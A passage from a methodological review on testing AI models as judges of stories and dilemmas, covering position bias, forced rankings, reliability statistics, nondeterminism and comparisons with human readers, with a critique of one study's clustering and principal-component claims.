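A model that picks "The Orchard" over "The Ferry" in half of all comparisons might have no preference, or it might always answer "A". If the researcher swaps which story is labeled "A" in half of the comparisons, as good practice requires, a model that always answers "A" will choose each story exactly half the time.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026) call this habit position lock in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. If an examiner reverses the options on half the papers, the student will have chosen each side 50% of the time, and the examiner may conclude that the student has balanced views.

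Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as workplace trade-offs. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it picked the other option when the order was reversed. The researchers counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. They also scored how firmly each model chose, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for the same choice every time.

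Three models looked undecided by this index. Won and colleagues then tested them again through the developers' programming interfaces with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Locked dilemmas, first setup | Locked dilemmas, with reasoning | Index, first setup | Index, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 22% | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.64 |
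| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 17% | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Most of the apparent neutrality disappeared. Reasoning was only part of the cause, since Opus already reached 0.66 through the programming interface without it. The software around the model therefore also affected the results, which is a concern for studies like Otsuka's that use ordinary browser pages. Reasoning also doesn't help every judge, as Qwen3-32B's verdicts on long creative texts showed.

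Some dilemmas will look locked by chance. A model that chooses at random in 20 comparisons has a 41.2% chance of favouring each letter and a 17.6% chance of an even split. The chance that it favours the same letter in both orders is 2 × 0.412², or about 34%, which is roughly 6 of 18 dilemmas. Sonnet's nine locked dilemmas are too close to this figure to establish a lock, but the results for DeepSeek and Opus are harder to explain by chance.

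Won and colleagues also tried eight questions of taste, including a choice of café name and a choice of melody. Opus scored just 0.03 on the index. They did not measure position lock for these questions, so the low score could mean either that Opus had no preference or that it kept choosing the same letter. The same ambiguity would arise in a study of literary taste.

Feng and colleagues found that nearly all of one judge's ties came from the order in which it saw the answers. They collected four votes on each pair of chatbot answers, two in each order, and counted a two-two split as a tie. At a temperature of zero, the judge, a Qwen model, produced 929 ties. In 905 of them, all four votes went to whichever answer came first.

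Position seems to have mattered most where the judge had no clear preference. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of ties by 36.8 percentage points on items where the judge had been almost evenly divided, but by only 0.7 points on items where it had clearly favoured the correct answer. A judge of short stories could likewise choose the best and worst by their content and rank the rest by their position in the prompt.

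If the order of the options never changes, position lock looks like a preference instead of neutrality. Didenko and colleagues built a test of cultural values from scenarios that each had two acceptable options in a fixed order. They could identify the side that counted towards the score in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that always chose the second option would therefore appear to hold strong values. Their pilot found no substantial order effect, although its records don't include which models or how many scenarios it covered.

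### Six stories the model cannot separate

A model ranking ten stories might always put the same two at the top, in the same order, and the same two at the bottom. If it has no preference among the other six, the no-ties rule still forces it to give them separate places, from third to eighth.

If the model orders those six at random in each session, how well will two sessions agree? The top and bottom stories don't move. For k stories in random order, the expected sum of squared rank differences is k(k² − 1)/6, which is 35 for six stories. The average Spearman correlation between two sessions is therefore

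1 − (6 × 35)/(10 × 99) = 0.79.

The six middle stories form 15 of the 45 pairs, so a third of the pairwise orders in each session are random. The correlation between sessions is still 0.79, which could be mistaken for a sign of a stable ranking. Even if the second session reversed the middle six completely, the correlation would be 0.58.

The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of stories, on the assumption that the stories the model can't separate are next to each other in the ranking.

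| Stories without a preference | Pairs decided by chance (of 45) | Average correlation between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00 |

Only two of Otsuka's six systems, NotebookLM and Grok 3, had an average correlation above 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 0.55. A model that put most of the stories in random order would thus have been the third most consistent judge in the study. Grok 3's 0.83 could come from putting five or six stories in random order, but small random changes in all ten scores could also produce it.

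Averaging ranks over many sessions would bring all six middle stories close to 5.5, but after seven sessions their averages would typically still range from about 4.6 to 6.4. A researcher who sorted the stories by those averages would put the middle six in an order produced entirely by chance.

Now suppose the model breaks ties by ranking whichever story comes first in the prompt higher. If the stories always appear in the same order, every session produces the same ranking and the correlation is 1. The 15 pairs without a preference are then ranked as consistently as the other 30, so repeating the session would not reveal which pairs were ties.

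List position doesn't seem to have determined the two steadiest rankings, NotebookLM's and Grok 3's, though it could have settled a few close pairs. NotebookLM gave the same ranking seven times. Its order, roughly reconstructed from Otsuka's four published patterns, is I, B, H, D, F, E, C, G, A, J. This has a correlation of −0.04 with alphabetical order, so if the prompt listed the stories from A to J, NotebookLM did not simply follow the list. Its middle six stories don't follow the alphabet either. For Grok 3 the correlation is 0.30, which can easily arise by chance with ten stories.

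### What the ten-point minimum adds

Ten different whole-number scores already span at least 9 points, for example from 80 to 89. The 10-point minimum therefore rules out only runs of ten consecutive numbers. A model can meet it by changing 89 to 90, which leaves the order of the stories the same.

The minimum spread would have more effect if the judges used decimals, since they could then give ten different scores from 84.0 to 84.9. Otsuka's prompt did not require whole numbers, but the highest and lowest scores reported for each story are all whole numbers, so the judges probably didn't use decimals.

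At least some sessions had spreads far above the minimum without needing the requirement. Story A once scored 48, and Story C never scored below 76, so the scores in that session spanned at least 28 points. Story J's lowest score was 56, so the scores in the session with the 56 spanned at least 20.

Otsuka standardised the scores before looking for patterns in them. The usual method is to subtract a session's average from each score and divide by the session's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores are spread. This removes differences in span between sessions. Suppose the ten stories score 70, 72, 74 and so on up to 88 in one session, and 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95 in another. The scores span 18 points in the first session and 45 in the second, but the standardised scores are identical, with the top story at about 1.57 in both.

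Standardising each session's scores makes sense when one model uses a wider range of numbers than another for the same differences in quality. But it discards whatever the range can show about how different the stories seemed. A session in which the model barely distinguished the stories gets the same weight as one in which it rated one a masterpiece and another a failure. Standardising preserves the relative gaps within a session, so a story scored far below the other nine still stands out.

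Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, so the minimum span can't affect it unless it changes the order of the stories. The minimum can affect statistics based on raw scores, such as the variance of each story's scores, but those statistics then partly measure how closely the model follows the prompt. Raising the minimum to 30 points would only inflate the differences between scores.

Dropping the minimum spread, allowing ties and reporting the actual spread would be more informative. If a model scores one set of stories from 83 to 86 and another from 55 to 92, it probably rates the second set as more varied. This comparison works best within one model, because models use the scale differently.

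### Testing for indifference

The researcher can rerun the prompt with ties allowed by removing the no-ties rule and the minimum span, adding a sentence such as "Give two stories the same score if you do not think either is better," and changing nothing else. If the model then often ties "The Ferry" and "The Signal", the order it gave them when ties were forbidden needs further evidence.

A model that ties two stories in this condition may still prefer one, as Landesberg's results show. If "The Ferry" still beats "The Signal" in nearly every forced ranking, with the stories in different orders, the model has a weak preference that its scores were too coarse to show. If the winner keeps changing, the tie was probably a better description of the model's preferences than any forced ranking. A model that never ties may have a clear preference in every pair, or it may tend to avoid ties, as GPT-4.1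 did.

Researchers should decide in advance how to count ties, because the choice can change the result. Feng and colleagues measured how lowering the temperature affected the accuracy of four-vote verdicts. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.88 percentage points when two-two splits counted as no decision, and a gain of 7.97 points when a coin flip settled them. Neither effect could be distinguished from zero, but the difference between them could. In a ranking of stories, the usual method is to give tied stories the average of the places they share, which avoids both discarding ties and settling them by chance.

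A set can include a second copy of one story under a different letter. Neither copy is better, so any difference between their scores comes from the no-ties rule or from noise. If the two copies are 3 points apart on average, a 3-point gap between two different stories in one session is weak evidence that one is better.

The duplicate also shows how the model breaks ties. The researcher varies which copy comes first and records which one scores higher. If the earlier copy scores higher in at least nine of ten sessions, its position is probably the reason, since that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. When ties are allowed, the two copies should get the same score.

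A middling story is the best one to duplicate, because a copy of the favourite would take up one of the top places. The model may detect the repetition and score the copies one point apart because of it, so the researcher should read the comments. Changing a few character names makes the copy less obvious, but the new names might affect the score. The researcher should leave these sessions out of the main ranking.

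**Shuffle, but also repeat one order.** Shuffling alone can't distinguish a model that breaks ties at random from one that breaks them by position. Comparing shuffled sessions with repeats of a single order can. For the model with six middle stories, the average correlations would be:

| How the model orders the six stories | Same order every time | Shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.79 | 0.79 |
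| By position in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| By a weak but steady preference | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row would look the same if the model broke ties by length or another fixed feature of the stories. Detecting that requires changing the stories.

Real results will be less tidy, because random variation also affects stories that the model does prefer, so it helps to look at individual pairs. If one story beats another in nine or ten of ten shuffled sessions, the model probably prefers it. Coin flips would produce a result that one-sided about 2% of the time. Pairs that split six to four or five to five show no sign of a preference.

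For the pairs that remain doubtful, the researcher can run direct comparisons and apply the test by Won and colleagues. Six stories make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair 20 times in each order takes 600 prompts. A model choosing at random would appear locked on about five of the 15 pairs, and on nine or more only about 3% of the time. Didenko and colleagues recommend similar checks for questions without a right answer, such as counting how often the choice changes when the options are swapped.

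A cheaper alternative is to ask for the probability that one story is better than the other. A probability near 50% suggests no clear preference, though such estimates are rough. When Landesberg tried this with chatbot answers, the judge's probabilities missed the actual results by 12 percentage points on average. The first answer won only 46% of the time when the judge gave it a 60% to 80% chance of being better.

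The researcher also needs to keep the full text of every answer. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 10.3% of its answers when Won and colleagues used the programming interface, often because it objected to reducing a complex judgment to one letter. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 answers, but the software that extracted the choices picked out a stray "A" or "B" from those answers, which made the dilemma look locked. A ranking study should report refusals and forbidden ties, because rerunning the prompt until the model complies would hide the cases in which it was least likely to choose.

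Ten shuffled sessions with ties forbidden, ten with ties allowed, ten repeats of one order and ten with a duplicate story add up to just under a million words of fiction for a set the size of Otsuka's. If the model shows no consistent preference among the six middle stories, the researcher can report them as sharing places three to eight and base any claim about the model's preferences on the other four.

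## Repeating the ranking and reading the statistics

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two runs of the same test. In a ranking study, it measures how well one session predicts the next.

Each session samples its scores from the probabilities the model assigns to them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean score, weighted by these probabilities, with the single most likely score. Using the mean identified the better chatbot answer more often in 92 of 120 tests. Averaging scores over many sessions approximates that mean, so repetition can improve a ranking as well as show how noisy it is.

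The probabilities within one session can also understate the variation between sessions. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before scoring, the average spread of its scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoning had already determined most of the score, and a new session may produce different reasoning.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good chatbot answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. The average was 2.9% for 14 of the pairs and 23.6% for the other 15, which came mainly from coding, writing and reasoning tasks. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so position may have caused some of the disagreement.

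On average, the majority result from 11 trials matched the majority result from all 50 with 95% probability. The less stable pairs needed 15 trials to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Otsuka used seven sessions, which may therefore be enough to identify a clear preference but not a close one.

The percentage of identical answers can exaggerate reliability. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a judge that uses one of two labels 95% of the time, so that two runs would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. They used Krippendorff's alpha instead, which corrects for chance agreement. For comparisons of chatbot conversations, their most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, had an alpha of only 0.563 and gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time.

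Some judges score much more consistently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were identical across three runs at a temperature of zero. But agreement between the study's two judges was only 0.627 (Krippendorff's alpha), so one model's consistency didn't mean that another would give the same scores.

### Temperature, servers and stored answers

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The verdicts on one pair still split evenly.

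*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a likely cause, drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process many users' requests in batches. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. The probabilities for one request may therefore vary with the number of other requests the server is handling.

These tiny differences matter most for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affected tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model is almost certain to give a story 95, the score will stay the same, but if 84 and 85 are about equally likely, it may change. Under a no-ties rule, that change can alter later scores too, because the next story can't have a score that is already taken.

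A seed fixes the random choices but not the rounding, so Otsuka's Gemini sessions, which all had a seed of 0, could have started to diverge at one close decision. Or the service may not have applied the seed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give different outputs over time, and it provides a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help them track such changes.

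Researchers can't control every setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. In three runs of the same software task, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed near 96%, but the number of valid results changed for 10 of the 43 items. Similarly, a story's steady average can hide changes in its rank.

Setting the temperature to zero, where the model allows it, may reduce accuracy somewhat. On a test of whether summaries match their sources, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the majority verdict from three ordinary runs with the verdict from one run without random sampling. The majority verdict did better for all three judges, by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

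A platform may also return a stored answer, which would make repetition pointless. NotebookLM's seven identical rankings could come from a steady preference, a temperature near zero or a stored answer, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. If the wording of the comments differs between sessions while the scores stay the same, a stored answer is unlikely. A researcher planning a new study can also add a harmless detail to each prompt, such as a session number, so that no two requests are identical.

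All of Otsuka's sessions took place on one day, so they don't show whether the rankings would last. Repeating them some months later might not show this either, because the model behind a product may have changed. NotebookLM, for example, switched models again in June 2026, this time to Gemini 3.5, according to Ars Technica's *Gemini 3.5 and Antigravity come to Google NotebookLM* (2026).

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

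Suppose that a model ranks the stories in k sessions, and any two sessions have a correlation of r. If each session's scores have a variance of 1, the sessions share a part with variance r, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging k sessions leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the noise by k. The shared part's proportion of the average is then

alpha = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

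This is the standardised form of Cronbach's alpha. It estimates how reliable the average of all the sessions is, while r describes agreement between two single sessions. Krippendorff's alpha, like r, describes agreement between single sessions, so the two alphas aren't interchangeable.

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the five-run average, exactly as the formula predicts.

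The table applies the formula to Otsuka's mean correlations and shows how many sessions each system would need for an alpha of 0.90.

| System | Mean correlation | Alpha from the formula | Alpha reported | Sessions needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 8 |
| o3 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 14 |
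| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 81 |

The small differences from the reported values probably arise because Otsuka calculated alpha from scores and the mean correlations from ranks. The formula also explains why o3 has a respectable alpha despite weak agreement between sessions. Even Gemini could reach an alpha of 0.90 with 81 runs if its average correlation stayed at 0.10.

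Averaging also makes human ratings more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. For the average of three people's ratings, the formula gives 0.74 to 0.78.

A high alpha doesn't show that a model has a preference about every story, either. The model in the earlier example that ordered its six middle stories at random had a mean correlation of 0.79. Over seven sessions, that gives an alpha of 0.96, the same as Grok 3's.

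In psychological testing, *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* cites a recommended maximum alpha of 0.90, because higher values may mean that some items repeat the same question in different words. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, adjusted a three-item questionnaire for such overlap, and its alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Ranking sessions are supposed to repeat the same question, so a high alpha is not a problem in itself. But if NotebookLM returned a stored answer, its alpha of 1.00 came from one measurement copied six times.

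With only ten stories, the mean correlation is also uncertain. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives roughly 0.17 to 0.73 for o3 and 0.30 to 0.82 for Sonnet 4. Otsuka describes a clear hierarchy of consistency. The gap between Grok 3 and Gemini is certainly large, but the order of o3 and Sonnet 4 could easily change with another ten stories.

### How much independent evidence there is

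Forty-two sessions sound like a lot of data, but repeated sessions from a consistent system add little new information about models in general. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The same formula can give a rough idea of how much Otsuka's sessions overlap. Seven Grok 3 sessions with a correlation of 0.83 count as about 1.2 independent rankings, and NotebookLM's seven count as one. All six systems together provide about 13 independent rankings. The repeated sessions help establish how Grok 3 ranks the stories, but they can't replace rankings from more models.

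If 42 sessions count as 13, the standard errors of the stories' average scores are about 1.4 to 2.9 points, while the averages of nine of the ten stories are within 4.5 points of one another. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for the German public sector, had a similar problem. Its 95% intervals for repeated judgments were about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models, so it recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

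Different models aren't fully independent, either. Hossain and colleagues tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers where the correct choice was known. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Six leading models from four companies had a correlation of 0.44 and were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges.

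Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five small models to the six leading ones helped, raising the count from 1.9 to 3.8.

Ignoring this overlap can make a result look significant when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of their data. They found a significant difference in 79% of the sets when they treated every judge's vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

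Fiction has no answer key, so nobody can calculate error correlations for Otsuka's judges. But the warning still applies if six models all rank "The Orchard" first. They may share a bias, such as one toward text that sounds machine-written, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than six independent opinions.

### Checking the counts and percentages

A random baseline shows what a statistic would look like if the models had no preferences. The researcher shuffles the scores among the stories within each session, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this about a thousand times. Alkhadim did something similar for the three-item questionnaire and found that random data could give an alpha as high as 0.37.

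The mean correlation among seven random rankings of ten stories should exceed about 0.14 (an alpha of about 0.53) only one time in twenty. Gemini's mean of 0.10 is below this threshold, and random rankings would reach it about one time in ten. They would reach ChatGPT-4.5's 0.28 less than once in 200 times, so its sessions had something in common, although none of its 21 individual correlations was significant.

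Those individual tests were very weak. Four of the six systems had at most one significant correlation out of 21, partly because Otsuka corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, whose threshold gets looser as more results are strong. A correlation has to reach about 0.85 if it is the only one of the 21 to pass, but only about 0.65 if they all pass. The counts of significant correlations, 21 for Grok 3 and 1 for Sonnet 4, therefore exaggerate the difference between their mean correlations of 0.83 and 0.55.

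NotebookLM gave each story the same score every time, with no ties between stories. The difference within each pair was therefore constant, which is always significant on this test, so all 45 pairs were bound to come out as significantly different. A program that repeated one random order seven times would get the same result.

The agreement on the top three stories is even less informative. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/21, and there are 21 pairs of sessions, so Otsuka probably counted the pairs whose top threes had at least one story in common. Two random top threes from ten stories share at least one story 71% of the time:

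1 − (7 × 6 × 5)/(10 × 9 × 8) = 0.71.

Gemini's 85.7% is then 18 pairs out of 21, when chance would give about 15. This explains how its agreement could be so high when its rankings were almost uncorrelated. The figure is probably not the share of the 21 top-three places that went to Gemini's three favourite stories, although that would also be a multiple of 1/21. If Gemini had given 18 of those places to the same three stories, and been as consistent at the bottom, its rankings would have correlated strongly.

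Standardising the scores reduces the difference between the largest and smallest story variances from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold. It also changes the most divisive story from Story A to Story G, which had only the fourth-largest raw variance. With the equivalent of only 13 independent rankings, chance alone could easily produce a two- or threefold difference between the largest and smallest of ten variances.

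### What the principal components pick out

Otsuka's four components explain 76.32% of the variance, which Otsuka takes as evidence that the differences between models are structured. Each session has a loading on each component, which measures how strongly the component's pattern appears in that session. A component's squared loadings add up to its size, so they show how much each system contributed to it.

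| Component | Share of all variance | Largest contributor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.15% | NotebookLM, 55% | ChatGPT-4.5, 19% |
| 2 | 19.42% | Grok 3, 66% | o3, 13% |
| 3 | 16.39% | Claude Sonnet 4, 60% | o3, 22% |
| 4 | 12.37% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45% | o3, 27% |

The first three components correspond to the three most consistent systems, in order, because a ranking that appears seven times accounts for a lot of the variance. The components therefore mostly show which systems repeated themselves, not dimensions of literary taste such as style or plot. Gemini dominates the fourth component only because three of its sessions happened to resemble one another, while three others point the opposite way.

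Keeping only one of NotebookLM's seven identical sessions would change the order of the components. I estimate from the loadings that Grok 3's pattern would come first, with about 23% of the variance, and NotebookLM's would fall to about 17%.

Ten stories allow at most nine components, because a session's standardised scores add up to zero, so any nine determine the tenth. Four components out of nine will explain a lot of the variance in almost any data. They would explain roughly 60% to 65% of it in 42 completely random rankings, according to an approximation from random matrix theory.

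A better baseline would preserve each system's consistency across sessions but make the systems' rankings unrelated to one another. The researcher can do this by shuffling the story labels at random, with a different shuffle for each system that applies to all seven of its sessions. A rough calculation gives 70% to 75% for this baseline, so most or all of the reported 76% could come from consistency within each system rather than agreement between systems.

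### Five clusters without a baseline

The silhouette scores reported earlier give little support for five clusters, and with k-means they slightly favour four. Otsuka also looked at the total squared distance within the k-means clusters, which measures how tightly the sessions fit together. It falls from 15.0 with three clusters to 10.1 with four, but only to 8.6 with five. The usual "elbow" rule, which stops adding clusters where the improvement levels off, also favours four.

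Otsuka preferred five clusters partly because of the shape of the tree diagram, which is acceptable for exploring data. But the paper also calls the structure statistically significant based on a silhouette score of 0.418, and a silhouette score isn't a significance test. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* counts clusters as present only when the score is at least 0.5.

No fixed cutoff suits all data, so a baseline from simulated data without clusters is more useful. Otsuka did not compute one. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* used such a baseline when re-examining a claim that depression has distinct subtypes. The best silhouette score in its data was 0.34, for three clusters, and the simulated data scored at least that high 19% of the time.

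The baseline for Otsuka's study should again preserve each system's consistency. Seven sessions of Grok 3 will form a group because Grok 3 repeats itself, and NotebookLM's seven identical points raise the average silhouette because the distance between them is zero. The interesting claim is that models from different companies share types of evaluation, and only groups that include models from more than one company are evidence for or against it.

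### What Otsuka's tables do support

The loadings also allow an estimate of how well the systems agreed. The correlation between two sessions is approximately the product of their loadings on each component, summed over the four components and divided by 1.11, the variance of a session in Otsuka's analysis. The estimate is rough because the four components leave out about a quarter of the variance.

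The average correlation between two sessions from different systems is about 0.05, so the six systems' rankings had almost nothing in common. Fourteen of the 15 pairs of systems have correlations between about −0.16 and 0.19. The correlation between the two steadiest systems, Grok 3 and NotebookLM, is about −0.01.

The exception is NotebookLM and ChatGPT-4.5, whose correlation is about 0.50. ChatGPT-4.5's sessions agreed more closely with NotebookLM's ranking than with one another, which is possible because NotebookLM's ranking didn't vary between sessions. Averaging ChatGPT-4.5's seven sessions raises the correlation to about 0.8. This is a hint that NotebookLM's order wasn't arbitrary, even if a cache did repeat it. But with 15 pairs, chance would produce at least one correlation this strong about one time in 15.

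NotebookLM's correlation with the Gemini judge, which probably ran a version of the same model, is about −0.11. Gemini's repeated rankings barely correlated with each other, so they couldn't have correlated closely with any other ranking.

The data therefore support a narrower version of Otsuka's central finding. Grok 3 and NotebookLM each ranked these ten stories consistently on that day, but their rankings differed from each other. Sonnet 4, o3 and ChatGPT-4.5 showed weaker tendencies that still exceeded chance, while Gemini's rankings can't be distinguished from random ones. The data don't establish five types of critic or a small set of dimensions behind the models' judgments. They also can't separate a model's preferences from the effects of story order, hidden settings or stored answers.

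### What to report

- **Agreement between single sessions.** Give the mean correlation for each system and the number of sessions. If alpha appears, put it next to the mean correlation.
- **Intervals.** Calculate them in a way that reflects the number of stories, since extra sessions can't make up for a small set.
- **Two shuffled baselines.** Shuffle the scores within each session to test whether a system is consistent at all. Swap labels system by system to test whether different systems share anything.
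- **Results without duplicates.** Repeat any pooled analysis with one copy of each identical ranking, and again with one average ranking per system.
- **Definitions.** State exactly what a measure such as "top-three agreement" counts and what value chance would give.
- **The choice of clusters.** Show the results for other numbers of groups, and name the sessions that change groups.
- **Conditions.** Record the date, model version, temperature, seed, story order and any system fingerprint for every session, and mark the settings that the platform hides.
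- **The full answers.** Publish the comments as well as the scores, so that readers can look for repeated text.

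## Comparing the rankings with human readers

Otsuka left a comparison with human readers for later research. Anyone who adds one has to decide which readers to ask. Literature professors, magazine editors and users of a story forum often want different things from a story, so a model's rankings may match one group's but not another's.

### Editors, juries and ordinary readers

Publication venue is the standard that takes the least work to use, because an editor has already judged the work, but it is coarse. The 90 poems in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* fall into three tiers of 30, so about a third of all possible pairs come from the same tier and have no correct order. A prize is usually even coarser, because it separates the winner from the other entries without ranking them.

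Venue can also be a poor guide to what ordinary readers like. The non-experts who had rated those poems in an earlier study often gave the lowest ratings to poems from the best magazine and the highest to poems from the beginners' forum, so their quality ratings correlated negatively with venue (−0.33, as mentioned earlier). Most of their other ratings also correlated negatively with venue, with the exception of novelty (0.38). A model that matched these readers' quality ratings perfectly would have failed the test by venue.

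### Why experts and lay readers disagree

Studies of whether people prefer human or AI stories have produced very different results. *The Reader is the Metric* combines five collections of ratings, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI text in four of these collections.

| Human writers | AI writers | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
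| Average writers | A small model trained on film synopses | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Writing students | 12 language models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 literary critics | 13.1% |
| *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The readers become more expert down the table, but the human writers also get better, so these percentages can't show how much expertise matters.

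The researchers therefore tried to work out what each reader was looking for. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in mood, and trained a separate program for each reader to predict that reader's choices from these features. They then grouped the readers by which features were most useful for predicting their choices, without using any information about their backgrounds.

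The readers fell into two groups. The choices of the first, mostly lay readers, depended more on sentence structure, range of vocabulary and ease of reading. The choices of the second, mostly experts, depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. The stories experts preferred were also less cheerful on average, and their neighbouring sentences were less closely related in meaning. A story with elaborate but readable sentences and a simple theme could therefore please the first group but bore the second.

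This is a plausible explanation for the conflicting verdicts, but the groups had read different stories. A feature can only help predict a reader's choices if it varies among the stories they read, so the two groups may partly reflect differences between the collections. Only 13 of the 101 readers were professional critics or writers.

In a better design, experts and lay readers judge the same texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did this with 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges, who compared human and AI excerpts with the same content. The writers never judged their own work, and everyone had to explain their choices. A study of model rankings could do the same and report the model's agreement with each group separately.

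### Professors, enthusiasts and very short stories

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues compared models with experts and enthusiasts, using a questionnaire called GrAImes that imitates how publishers assess submissions. Ten of its fifteen questions ask for a score from 1 to 5, for example on whether the story is credible or whether the reader would give it as a present. The other five ask for a written answer, such as the name of a publisher that might accept it.

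| Texts | Human judges | Model judges | Role in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Spanish microfictions by three writers | Five literature professors | Five, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Literary expert |
| Six Spanish microfictions by GPT-3.5 and a system called Monterroso | 16 members of a YouTube channel about literature | 16, including Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Keen reader |
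| 12 *New Yorker* stories and 36 by older models | Ten experts from an earlier study | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o | Expert with a fine arts degree and experience of teaching and editing |

The third prompt also listed seven aspects for the models to consider, including originality, characterisation and marketability. The researchers couldn't set the temperature on the website they used.

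The paper concludes that models can't replace human judges, because their agreement with humans was below 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. For the experiment with professors, the paper gives 150 values, one for each combination of professor, model and story. They average about −0.09; 103 are negative, and the highest is 0.584. The models didn't agree with one another either, with an alpha of 0.016.

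However, these figures don't measure how well the rankings agreed. Each one compares a professor's ten scores for a single story with a model's, and the models' scores were generally higher. Two judges can put the stories in the same order and still get a low alpha because one gives higher scores.

The average scores suggest more agreement between the models and the professors. Both gave their highest averages to the two stories by the most established writer. The professors' two lowest were stories 3 and 6, and the models' were 3 and 5. Two random rankings of six stories would share a top two one time in 15, so this match is only weak evidence of agreement.

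The results for the enthusiasts are harder to use. According to the paper's text, the models' scores clustered near 5 while the enthusiasts averaged about 2.5, but in the paper's table the models also average about 2.5. The agreement tables for two enthusiasts share 13 of their 16 rows, shifted by three models, so at least one table must be wrong. Both groups did tend to prefer GPT-3.5's stories to Monterroso's.

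The 48 longer stories came from the study that introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts a psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues put their own questions to the newer models and converted the scores to yes or no to compare the two protocols. All three models gave the *New Yorker* stories the highest average, as the experts had. But GPT-5's averages were 4.27 for the *New Yorker* stories and 4.25 for GPT-4's, so it barely separated two groups that experts found very different. The models may also have recognised some of the published stories.

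### Eleven qualities, one model judge

In their study of Reddit and AI stories, Tutone and colleagues also checked how well Llama 3.3 70B's scores matched human readers' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 of the 100 AI stories.

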